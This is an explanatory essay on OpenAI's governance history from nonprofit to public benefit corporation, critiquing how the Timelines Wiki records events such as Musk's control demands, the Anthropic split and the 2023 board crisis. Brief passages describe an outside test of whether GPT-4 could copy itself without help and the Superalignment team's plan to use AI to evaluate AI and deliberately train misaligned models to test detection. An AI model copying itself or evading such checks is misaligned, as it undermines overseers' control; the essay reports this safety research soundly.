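# OpenAI from nonprofit to public benefit corporation, and how the Timelines Wiki records it

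## What the Timelines Wiki page is and how it was made

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity without having to earn a return for anyone. Musk left the board in February 2018, citing a "potential future conflict of interest" with Tesla's AI work, according to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026). In 2019 the nonprofit set up a capped-profit subsidiary, whose investors could earn only up to a fixed multiple of what they put in. Microsoft became its main backer and had invested more than $13 billion, according to Wikipedia's article on OpenAI. Around the end of 2020 a group of senior researchers left and started a rival, Anthropic. In November 2023 the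 nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, then reinstated him five days later. Musk sued in February 2024 over the turn to profit. That May, the two heads of the Superalignment team, OpenAI's group for controlling AI much smarter than people, resigned. In October 2025 the capped-profit subsidiary became a public benefit corporation (PBC), OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of it.

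### Charities, benefit corporations and attorneys general

The nonprofit is a charity, so it has no owners or shareholders, and nobody may pocket its surplus. Like the directors of any company, its directors have to take reasonable care over their decisions and keep their private interests out of them, but they serve the purpose written into the charity's founding documents. If they come to believe that a profitable product harms that purpose, they may stop selling it, even if that would look perverse in an ordinary business, and the lost money does not by itself put them in the wrong. This is why, in 2023, a handful of directors could dismiss the head of a company worth tens of billions of dollars without asking its investors.

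A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose shareholders may receive dividends and sell their shares. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose stated in its charter. The law does not set how much weight each gets, so the public purpose does not automatically take priority. Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue over the balancing, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

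A charity has no shareholders to sue a board that breaches its duties, so American states give that job to their attorneys general. The attorney general of Delaware has authority over the OpenAI nonprofit because the founders incorporated it there, and the attorney general of California does because it works and holds assets there. Their power matters most when a charity transfers assets, because a transfer for less than the assets are worth gives public wealth to private owners. In 2025 the assets were the nonprofit's control of the capped-profit company's management and its claim on profits above the investors' caps. OpenAI therefore had to satisfy both attorneys general before it could carry out the recapitalization, which exchanged capped interests for ordinary shares.

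### Authorship and structure

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of OpenAI* ("the timeline") sets out this history in one long dated table. Issa Rice wrote the first version, and Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography dates Rice's *Timeline of OpenAI* (2018) to 8 February 2018. As of an edit on 5 May, Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of OpenAI* (2018) had only two periods, "Background" and "Establishment", and its entry on OpenAI's launch was one sentence and a caution that news articles made the start sound later than it was. An edit five minutes later introduced OpenAI as "a non-profit safety-conscious artificial intelligence capabilities company."

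Most of the current timeline was written later. According to a credit at the foot of the timeline, a contributor called Sebastian expanded Rice's version "considerably", and a notice beside the credit points to funding information. A to-do page on Timelines Wiki links new timelines by Sebastian Sanchez to a website where Vipul Naik keeps a public account of contract work. Sebastian is therefore very probably Sanchez, and the work was very probably paid. Naik also reviews the results. In a July 2023 review on the wiki's *Talk:Timeline of OpenAI* page, Naik asked for an explicit note that many research papers have no entry of their own, and the timeline now has one. Naik also pointed out that the departures that led to Anthropic were missing, and that item is ticked as done too. These pages show no link between the money and OpenAI or a competitor. The credits suggest that two writers and one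 reviewer made a great many of the choices about emphasis.

The newest stored copy of the timeline dates from 14 June 2026. It begins with sample questions, then divides the history into four periods: nonprofit research (2015–2018), scaling and commerce (2019–2021), mass adoption (2022–2023) and an era of "institutional power" from 2024. A short paragraph for each year from 2015 to 2025 follows. The full table takes up most of the page. Each row has a date, a caption, an event type such as "Research" or "Partnership", and a few sentences of detail. The last row, the only one for 2026, covers the 31 March funding round that valued OpenAI at $852 billion. Measures of public interest follow the table. Yearly mentions of OpenAI in Google Scholar rise from 129 in 2015 to 13,900 in 2022, then jump to 51,800 in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year. Two charts track Google searches and Wikipedia page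 views.

Readers can sort the table by event type, which works well for finding product releases but poorly for tracing who controls OpenAI, because the relevant events are spread across several types. Altman's dismissal is under "Team" with ordinary hires, Musk's lawsuit is under "Legal", his 2025 bid for the nonprofit is under "Acquisition offer", and the recapitalization is under "Reorganization", a type that the guide at the top of the page does not list. The page's opening description has also not been updated to match the table. It still describes OpenAI as a nonprofit with a subsidiary called OpenAI Limited Partnership, a structure that dates from 2019 and no longer exists.

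### Which events get a row

The timeline's stated rules include most OpenAI blog posts, along with product releases, partnerships, and the arrival or departure of people important to OpenAI's research or governance. They exclude routine staff changes, minor donors and many research papers, though some of those papers appear on the talk page. Such limits help keep a timeline manageable. Timelines Wiki's *Inclusion criteria for full timeline in timelines* recommends a maximum of 300 to 500 rows because people and browsers struggle with more. It also leaves detailed staff histories, including OpenAI's, to a separate site called Org Watch.

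A rule that admits most of a company's own posts gives the company a good deal of influence over its timeline. The wiki's contributors know this, and write in the same guidance that a good timeline needs rows "the subject would never include about itself". The OpenAI page has a fair number of these, including rows on copyright suits and on a report that OpenAI lobbied to weaken European AI regulation, but the company's influence still shows. Fifteen of the 44 rows for 2024 record partnerships, eight of them with news or magazine publishers, while the resignations of both Superalignment heads share one row.

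The page warns against treating such proportions as facts about OpenAI. Well-documented or clearly dated events are more likely to be included, so the table does not establish that OpenAI pursued more partnerships in one year than in another. Timelines Wiki's *Representativeness of events in timelines* explains that writers mostly add events as they read, following references from one source to the next, and nobody formally tests whether the result is representative. Counts are reliable only when a list is complete, as the wiki's list of nontrivial publications by the researcher Carl Shulman was when its author first wrote it. The same policy page cautions against comparing timelines by different people, who may have different standards for inclusion, and gives one timeline by Rice and one by Sebastian as its example. Both have worked on the OpenAI page, one after the other, so a dense stretch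 of the table may reflect who was working on it and when, as much as how eventful the period was.

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline coherence and editorial vision* encourages "prelude" rows about the time before a subject existed. Writers have the most freedom over what to include in these rows, which frame everything after them. The OpenAI timeline opens with Musk calling AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in October 2014 and Altman writing something similar four months later. Both rows were already there in May 2018, when the page's period summary also began with Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which is no longer in the summary. The opening rows present OpenAI as a response to a danger, which matches what the founders were saying in public. A different writer could have framed the story differently by starting with the competition for researchers between Google's laboratories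 and everyone else.

### The sources

About 120 of the 423 references in the June 2026 copy of the timeline lead to OpenAI's own pages. These pages are about as good a source as any for the date of a release or the names in an announcement, but they give a press office's account of the reasons behind a decision. The wiki's guide for contributors, *Detail construction for full timeline in timelines*, says that material from advocates and marketers tends to be one-sided, so a writer should go to the original sources and to what others were saying at the time. The row on OpenAI's launch follows this advice less closely than it did in May 2018, when it cited the *New York Times*, TechCrunch and OpenAI's announcement. It now cites only the announcement.

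The yearly summaries above the table are less well sourced than the table itself. One article, "The History of OpenAI" on the site LXA Hub, supports six of the eleven paragraphs. Those for 2023, 2024 and 2025 have no references, and the one for 2025 omits the recapitalization. A reference number also doesn't guarantee support, because both sources for the March 2025 funding round appear elsewhere on the page with access dates before the round closed.

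The timeline's most cited source by far is "OpenAI Email Archives: From Musk v. Altman", a collection on the discussion forum LessWrong. It is cited 26 times, mainly in rows labelled "Team discussion", which summarise what the founders wrote to one another about money, hiring and control. These messages are public because Musk and OpenAI went to court. Musk wanted to show that the founders had promised a charity, while OpenAI wanted to show that he had favoured a for-profit himself, and published one of its replies under the title "Elon Musk Wanted an OpenAI for Profit".

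Opponents in a lawsuit chose which emails to publish, which limits what a reader can safely conclude from them. An email is strong evidence that its author wrote those words on that day, years before anyone was preparing for trial. It is weaker evidence of what the author believed, particularly when Altman and Musk were bargaining with each other, and very weak evidence about anything the published emails leave out. The rivalry helps somewhat, because if one side quotes a thread misleadingly, the other side usually has the rest of it and a strong reason to publish it. But this check fails for messages that embarrass both sides or that neither legal team could use. For example, an argument among researchers in 2017 about safety practice could have filled dozens of inboxes without being relevant to what Musk had been promised.

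The lawsuit also skews the table toward the early years. Musk took part in or received many of these threads and left the board in February 2018, so the table has fewer of the leadership's private disagreements after that. This doesn't mean that the leadership argued less. In July 2026 the software developer Simon Willison quoted a later email, which Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022 and which the Musk case had brought to light. Altman wanted to make a release soon, before the competitor Stability or someone else did, and added that such releases discourage others from putting out similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. The timeline's access date for its email collection is December 2024. A reader can probably learn more about OpenAI's commercial thinking just before ChatGPT from one such email than from another dozen threads from 2016.

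### Event and interpretation in the same row

Rows on the timeline rarely give only bare facts, because the wiki's guidance on details requires each row to make sense alone and to explain why the event mattered, including for reasons that emerged only later. For example, the row for 27 April 2016 records the release of OpenAI Gym, a toolkit for developing and comparing reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error from rewards. The row also describes Gym as the company's first public software contribution, one that established its identity as an open laboratory, "a posture it would gradually move away from as commercial pressures increased".

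The row's three sources are OpenAI's own post, an article in *Wired* and one in Business Insider, all accessed in the first days of March 2018. They can support the release but not the remark about later commercial pressure, because the capped-profit company did not exist until a year after those access dates. The remark may well be right, and according to the wiki's guidance, later significance is harder to reference than the event itself. But it is an editor's interpretation of the following decade, written in the same type and present tense as the date of the release.

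This does little harm for a software toolkit, but it matters more in the rows on governance. Several of those rows seem to have been edited recently, since 59 references share the access date of 27 April 2026, including those for the May 2024 resignations and the recapitalization. Each of those two rows cites two news articles and no primary document, although the wiki's guidance recommends including one. Both also contain a good deal of judgement. According to the recapitalization row, the new structure "resolves the legal and governance tension" that dated from 2019, but the row ends with critics who still doubt the nonprofit's independence and the valuation of its assets.

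## Founding, the capped-profit company and the split that led to Anthropic, 2015–2021

OpenAI's founders announced the laboratory on 11 December 2015. In the announcement, which the Future of Life Institute (2015) reprinted, they named nine donors, including Musk, Altman, the investor Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business, and said these donors had committed $1 billion in total. The founders expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years.

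The figure came from Musk. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wrote that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever nobody else provided. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The total, roughly $135 million, was about a seventh of the pledge. Musk later testified that he gave about $38 million in donations and office rent, and Altman testified that he gave $3.75 million, according to *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

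Some journalists treated the pledge as money OpenAI already had. Fortune (2019) still referred to a "$1 billion endowment" more than three years after the launch. The Timelines Wiki summary for 2015 more accurately calls the money a commitment, but neither the summary nor the rows for that year show how much OpenAI received.

Discounted computing was therefore valuable to OpenAI. In September 2016 Altman told Musk that Microsoft would supply $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, provided OpenAI would "evangelize" Microsoft's products. After Musk objected, Microsoft dropped the condition and changed the figure to $50 million. The two organisations announced a partnership that November.

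### Why donations looked too small

The founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In June 2017 Sutskever emailed Musk to explain why this was becoming expensive. Universities had once been able to compete with Google because a big cluster of computers let a laboratory run many experiments at once but could not speed up a single large one. Researchers had since learned to use hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs) in one experiment. Sutskever thought that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger than before. OpenAI (2024) published this email and most of the others from the dispute in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

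A month later Sutskever put numbers on it. OpenAI had 600 GPUs and needed 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had about 100,000 by his estimate. OpenAI's spending on hardware would then have to rise exponentially every year, though he believed that less than $10 billion of it would be enough for AGI. (The email dates from 12 July; the timeline has it in June.)

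A charity could plausibly have raised $18 million, so the case for a company rested on a forecast of how much money OpenAI would need in later years. In private notes from November 2017, Brockman put the need for 2018 at $150 million at most and doubted that more money would speed up the work yet. But OpenAI set out to raise $100 million from donors in 2018 and got just under $50 million, according to *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*, an update on the trial from The Verge. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that rich people who believed in AGI had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. Microsoft and other backers would put in billions only if they stood to earn a return, according to Fortune (2025). *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) identifies the need for enormous sums as the one thing the trial showed Musk and Altman agreeing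 on.

### Musk's terms

Musk had doubts about the nonprofit from the start. In November 2015 he suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it, and in July 2017 he told Brockman that a charity had been the right structure early on but might no longer be. On 11 August an OpenAI program beat leading players one-on-one at the video game Dota 2. That night Musk called the win the "triggering event" for the next step.

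The first proposal was to split the new company's shares equally among Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Lopatto reported for The Verge that, according to Brockman's testimony, Musk turned it down and said he could start another AI company with one tweet. Musk wanted 50–60% of the shares and to be chief executive. He also wanted investors in the first round, where he would hold a supermajority, to appoint four directors, compared with three for the other founders. He wrote that he would "unequivocally" have initial control, but that this would "change quickly" as the board grew to perhaps 16 people and his influence fell to a quarter.

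The same proposal weakened this promise by requiring all but one of the existing directors to approve any new director, so any two could refuse. On a board of seven, Musk's four appointees could have kept their majority for as long as he liked. An earlier version of the offer would have given Musk three seats or a quarter of the seats, whichever was more. The timeline's row on that version wrongly describes the quarter as a maximum rather than a minimum, and also calls it a guaranteed majority.

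Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted, but on 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had been careless about what control would mean if the project succeeded. They said the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want such control, but he had also insisted on being chief executive, a job he claimed to hate, so that everyone would know who was in charge. He had argued that the others could always leave. They answered that once a company was on track to AGI, it would matter more than any individual. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory, might create an "AGI dictatorship", and they saw no sense in a structure that would let Musk create one himself. They also worried about buying the chip company Cerebras through Tesla, because Tesla owed its shareholders a return.

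In the same letter, they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him when his stated reasons kept changing, whether AGI was truly his main motivation, and how it connected to his political goals. They also blamed themselves for letting the prospect of money in two or three years drive their decisions. The Timelines Wiki row on this exchange covers the objections to Musk but omits the ones to Altman, which is unfortunate because the board had its own dispute with Altman six years later.

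Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over and that he would give no more money until the two men firmly committed to stay. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Musk had already withheld funds during the talks, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs.

Musk next proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla, with an immediate budget of $1 billion and more to follow. The staff did not want to work there. In January 2018 the founders considered selling a new digital currency to raise $10 billion. Altman relayed the safety team's worries about this plan, and Musk first agreed to it, then rejected it on the grounds that it would damage OpenAI's credibility. Early in February he forwarded an email suggesting that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow" and called this "exactly right". The timeline attributes the "cash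 cow" phrase to Musk, but he was endorsing someone else's words.

Musk left the board on 20 February. The public reason, and the only one in the timeline's row, was a possible conflict with Tesla's AI work. Musk told the staff that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla because he believed no other organization could raise enough money. So the conflict was real, but it followed from his judgement that OpenAI would fail without him or Tesla. In December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant against Google at 0%.

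### What the 2026 trial added

A jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The trial testimony added some details missing from the emails. Altman testified that Musk wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract limiting it to that period. When the others asked who would get control if he died, Musk apparently said that perhaps it should go to his children. Brockman testified that Musk wanted a large stake because he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. Both witnesses were defendants and had a strong reason to remember Musk unfavorably, though Musk also demanded control in his own emails.

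Musk had also used the charity's scientists at his own company. In 2017 he asked Brockman to bring a team of them to Tesla for a few weeks to help with its self-driving software. Another person familiar with the episode confirmed it to TechCrunch and said Tesla never reimbursed OpenAI, according to *Elon Musk said Sam Altman ‘stole’ a non-profit* (2026). One of the scientists, Andrej Karpathy, left for Tesla soon afterwards.

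The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* describes Brockman's private journal as the most damaging evidence against OpenAI. In November 2017 Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they were running a benefit corporation three months later, "then it was a lie". According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which prints more of the entry, Musk wanted the two men to commit by giving him two more board seats and agreeing not to quit for a time. Brockman was working out why they should not accept, and they never did. On this account, the line is closer to reluctance to make a promise he might break than to an admission of deceit.

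Other lines are harder to explain. Brockman wrote that he could not see them creating a for-profit "without a very nasty fight", and that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting one without him. He also thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit without Musk. OpenAI says the preference for a company was never a secret from Musk. But according to the timeline's summary, Musk's liaison Shivon Zilis had told him on 22 September that Brockman and Sutskever supported keeping the nonprofit and were willing to guarantee their commitment. Brockman also testified that the mission came first, while his journal had notes on how best to get a billion dollars for himself, as Local News Matters reported. On this evidence, OpenAI is right that Musk never objected to a for-profit as such, and Musk has a fair complaint that his co-founders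 were not fully open with him that autumn.

### The Charter and the capped-profit company

On 9 April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles. Altman had sent Musk a draft a week earlier, and Musk approved it without changes. In the Charter, OpenAI committed to spreading the benefits of AGI widely, doing research on long-term safety, staying at the technical frontier and cooperating with others. It also expected to publish less research in future for safety reasons. Its most unusual promise was to stop competing with any "value-aligned" and safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to assist it instead. This was meant to avoid a race in which competitive pressure prevented everyone from being careful. But the promise left OpenAI to judge which rivals had the right values, and keeping it would be expensive for a company with investors.

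In March 2018, Zilis told Musk that OpenAI was exploring investments with capped returns for large companies. Two weeks after the Charter came out, she described a subsidiary that would pay investors a fixed maximum. OpenAI (2019) announced the result, OpenAI LP, on 11 March 2019.

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership. The nonprofit controlled it as general partner, and investors and employees shared the profits as limited partners. Each limited partner signed an agreement that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes at any one time, and those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts. At the start, three of the eight directors, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked for the company. In a draft reply to Musk in October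 2022, OpenAI's leadership wrote that the board could also cancel all equity if safety required it.

Each limited partner negotiated a cap on returns. First-round investors included Hoffman's charitable foundation and Khosla Ventures. The cap for that round was 100 times the money invested, and OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds. Any returns above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have earned $1.5 billion, the nonprofit took the remaining $500 million. If it earned $600 million, the investor kept it all. The nonprofit therefore stood to gain much from the cap only if OpenAI was spectacularly successful. OpenAI thought AGI would bring that kind of success, worth "orders of magnitude" more than it would owe its investors and staff.

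The timeline's summary for 2019 describes OpenAI as moving "from a non-profit organization to a for-profit model", but omits that the nonprofit survived and was in control. The summary for 2023 again describes a move to a for-profit model.

### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they could build the most value by developing new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after creating safe AGI. Fifteen months later, OpenAI had a paid product. The product grew out of research that began in June 2018 with the model now known as GPT-1, which had about 117 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The researchers used the transformer, a design Google had published a year earlier. They trained the model on a large amount of unlabelled text and then adjusted it for particular tasks.

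GPT-2 followed in February 2019, with 1.5 billion parameters and training on 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI held back the full model because it feared misuse. OpenAI released a small version at once, a larger one in May, one with 774 million parameters in August and the full model in November. By then it had found that people thought the model's text convincing and that the text was hard to tell from human writing, but it had seen no evidence of misuse. Critics could take the lack of evidence as proof that the caution was unnecessary. OpenAI presented the staged release as a test case for releasing more powerful models.

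In January 2020 OpenAI researchers published "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", which found that a language model's error falls as a power law in its size, the amount of training data and the amount of computing used. The error is proportional to N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters and α is a small positive constant, so each tenfold increase in N cuts the error by the same fraction, as long as data and computing also increase enough. This gave the money a clearer purpose, because a laboratory could train small models, extrapolate from their results, and estimate how well a much larger one would perform before paying for it.

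In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to use only Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and to treat Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling new technology. In May 2020 Microsoft unveiled a supercomputer built for OpenAI with more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 GPUs, twice as many GPUs as Sutskever had asked for in 2017. The timeline places GPT-3's training on this machine "later the same year", but OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper nine days after the unveiling, so the training was already over.

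GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It could learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, but it was poor at arithmetic and multi-step reasoning, and it sometimes produced racist or sexist text. This time OpenAI did not release the model itself. From June 2020 it offered access through an API, which lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive text back. In September Microsoft bought an exclusive licence to GPT-3, but OpenAI kept selling access. The timeline dates OpenAI's first direct sale of a language model to March 2021, but OpenAI (2020) called the API "our first commercial product" about two months earlier.

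### The departures of 2020 and 2021

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei was leaving. Amodei had joined in 2016 to lead work on AI safety, later became vice president of research, and helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3. His sister Daniela also left, along with Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Tom Henighan, Benjamin Mann, Sam McCandlish, Chris Olah and others. In 2021 the group founded Anthropic, a public benefit corporation. Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on aligning AI with human intentions, left OpenAI around the same time but did not join them.

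OpenAI gave a brief, friendly explanation, saying the new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Amodei has since given a harsher one. The Decoder reports that he left because he had lost trust in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, who made the key decisions on governance, safety studies and releases, and that technical disagreements were not the reason. In 2026 he told an interviewer that success in the market and public opinion would count for more than "any drama about why who left what", according to Business Today (2026).

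The best evidence of a dispute about safety involves the Charter. According to a *New Yorker* investigation that thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands during the 2019 talks with Microsoft. The first was to preserve the promise to stop competing with a safer rival and assist it. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing that June, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman told the magazine that he did not remember the exchange. Tech Brew traces Amodei's position on the clause to his own notes, so the evidence for it is more than a rival's hindsight. The timeline's row on the investment does not mention a veto.

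But Amodei stayed for another eighteen months and accepted a promotion, so the veto alone cannot explain the departure. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the *Wall Street Journal*, in an article that To Vima republished, interviewed people on both sides and also found a long struggle over power and credit. Amodei was horrified in 2017 when OpenAI dismissed 10% to 20% of its 60 staff after Musk demanded a list of what each person had contributed. He considered quitting when Brockman raised the idea of selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. After Musk left, Amodei agreed to stay if Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, then learned that Altman had told those two they could fire him if he did a bad job.

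Later quarrels were pettier. Amodei kept Brockman off the language-model project and was angry about being left out of a meeting with Barack Obama. Altman accused both Amodeis of organising complaints about him to the board, which they denied. When Altman asked him to stay, Amodei said that he would need to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. In his last weeks at OpenAI, he wrote a memo contrasting companies that sell products with companies that serve the public good by researching AI's dangers. His ideal was 75% public good and 25% market.

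The timeline describes the split as "widely attributed to disagreements over the pace and safety of OpenAI's commercialization". This is a fair report of what people believe but an incomplete explanation, because it leaves out the personal distrust that Amodei himself puts first. The distrust is hard to separate from the disagreements over safety. If Altman did deny a clause that was in the text, the same incident gave Amodei both a safety grievance and a reason to doubt his word. The disagreement was not about whether to build large models, since the people who left had done much of the work on GPT-3.

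The row on Anthropic's founding misleadingly describes the company as known for "departing from OpenAI due to directional differences in 2019". Some of the differences date to 2019 and others to 2017, but the founders were still at OpenAI for almost all of 2020.

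## ChatGPT, the board crisis and the safety-team exits, 2022–2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a language model tuned for conversation, on 30 November 2022. It had more than 100 million users within two months, according to Timelines Wiki. Zilis, who was a director of the nonprofit at the time of the release, later testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about ChatGPT being released "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

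In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion and remained OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI released GPT-4, which accepts images as well as text, on 14 March. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, tested whether the model could copy itself without human help and found it ineffective at this.

On 5 July OpenAI announced the Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the usual ways of making a model follow human intentions rely on people judging its output, which people will not be able to do reliably for systems much smarter than themselves. The team therefore planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and run it on vast amounts of compute. To check that researcher's alignment, the team would use AI to help evaluate other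 AI and to search for bad behaviour. It would also train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its tests caught them. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over that time.

The timeline has no row for this announcement, although its rules allow most OpenAI blog posts and it has a row that month for a partnership with the freelancing site Upwork. The team first appears under May 2024, when OpenAI was dissolving it, and the timeline never mentions the promised computing power.

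### Five days in November 2023

Six people sat on the nonprofit's board in November 2023. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Hoffman, Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd had left earlier that year, and nobody had replaced them.

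Those vacancies made the dismissal possible. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). With three seats empty, he and the independent directors had four of the six votes.

The directors voted to remove Altman as chief executive on Thursday 16 November, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, and announced the decision the next day. They wrote that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board in its work. They named Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive (OpenAI, 2023). They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that he quit within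 hours and that three more people left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

The timeline dates the firing to 18 November, a day late. Its row on OpenAI's 6 November developer conference repeats the mistake by placing the conference twelve days before the crisis. The row on the firing gives the reason as a loss of confidence and leaves out the directors' only specific complaint, which was about candour.

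Altman set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house in San Francisco and spent more than twelve hours a day on calls. McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were telling employees there had been "an evil coup". OpenAI's executives warned the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembers it, Toner answered that it would be consistent with the mission.

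That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other first. He was on a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and was very unhappy about the idea. The other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. The timeline does not include the talks.

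On Sunday 19 November, after talks on Altman's return had failed, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then offered Altman and Brockman a new AI group of their own. On Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to follow them unless the whole board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone and that the directors had given no evidence for their allegations. Fortune (2023) counted over 500 signatures that day, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had soon signed. Murati and Sutskever were among them, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the firing.

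The board agreed to rehire Altman on Tuesday 21 November. OpenAI announced this late that evening in California, when it was already the 22nd on the East Coast, so the timeline's date for the reinstatement is defensible. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, took the other seat. The parties also agreed to an investigation, and Microsoft soon gained a non-voting observer on the board. The timeline's row on the deal mentions only that "several" of the directors who had voted against Altman resigned, so it doesn't show how much of a compromise the deal was.

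### Why the directors acted

Toner testified in 2026 that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She said the process began when Sutskever came to her with his own concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley described repeated crises and a culture in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she testified, according to Local News Matters.

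The directors had some concrete examples. In the winter of 2022, Altman told them that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. He did not tell them that Microsoft had tested the model in India without the committee's approval. McCauley heard this from an employee as she was leaving a board meeting, according to the *New Yorker* investigation that thezvi quotes. The directors were also surprised to find that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million venture fund, though he said he did not benefit from it. The timeline's row on the fund records that OpenAI was not an investor but does not name the owner.

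Sutskever wrote the longest complaint, a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He wrote it because the three independent directors had asked him for screenshots. He sent it only to them, as a disappearing email, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions "he would just find a way to make them disappear". The headline of Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) implies that he collected evidence for a year, but in the deposition the year refers to thinking about a removal.

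At the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer showed that the memo's weakness was its reliance on second-hand information. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, as did many of its stories. She had heard one of them, about Altman's earlier departure from the start-up investor Y Combinator, from another executive. Sutskever had not checked the stories with the people involved, and said it had not occurred to him to do so. One section accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought of a safety review for the model GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever never asked Kwon about this and could not say whether the review had taken place. He now thinks second-hand knowledge should be investigated further, but he denied having learned any facts that changed his view.

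Murati's testimony fills part of this gap. Futurism's *Under Oath* reported that she told the court Altman had wrongly assured her that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. This looks like a first-hand account of the same episode. The wrong assurance could have been an honest mistake, but she also said that he was sometimes deceptive and would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite". Although her testimony supports much of the board's complaint, she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, and she pressed the directors to justify the firing more fully because she feared the company was about to fall apart.

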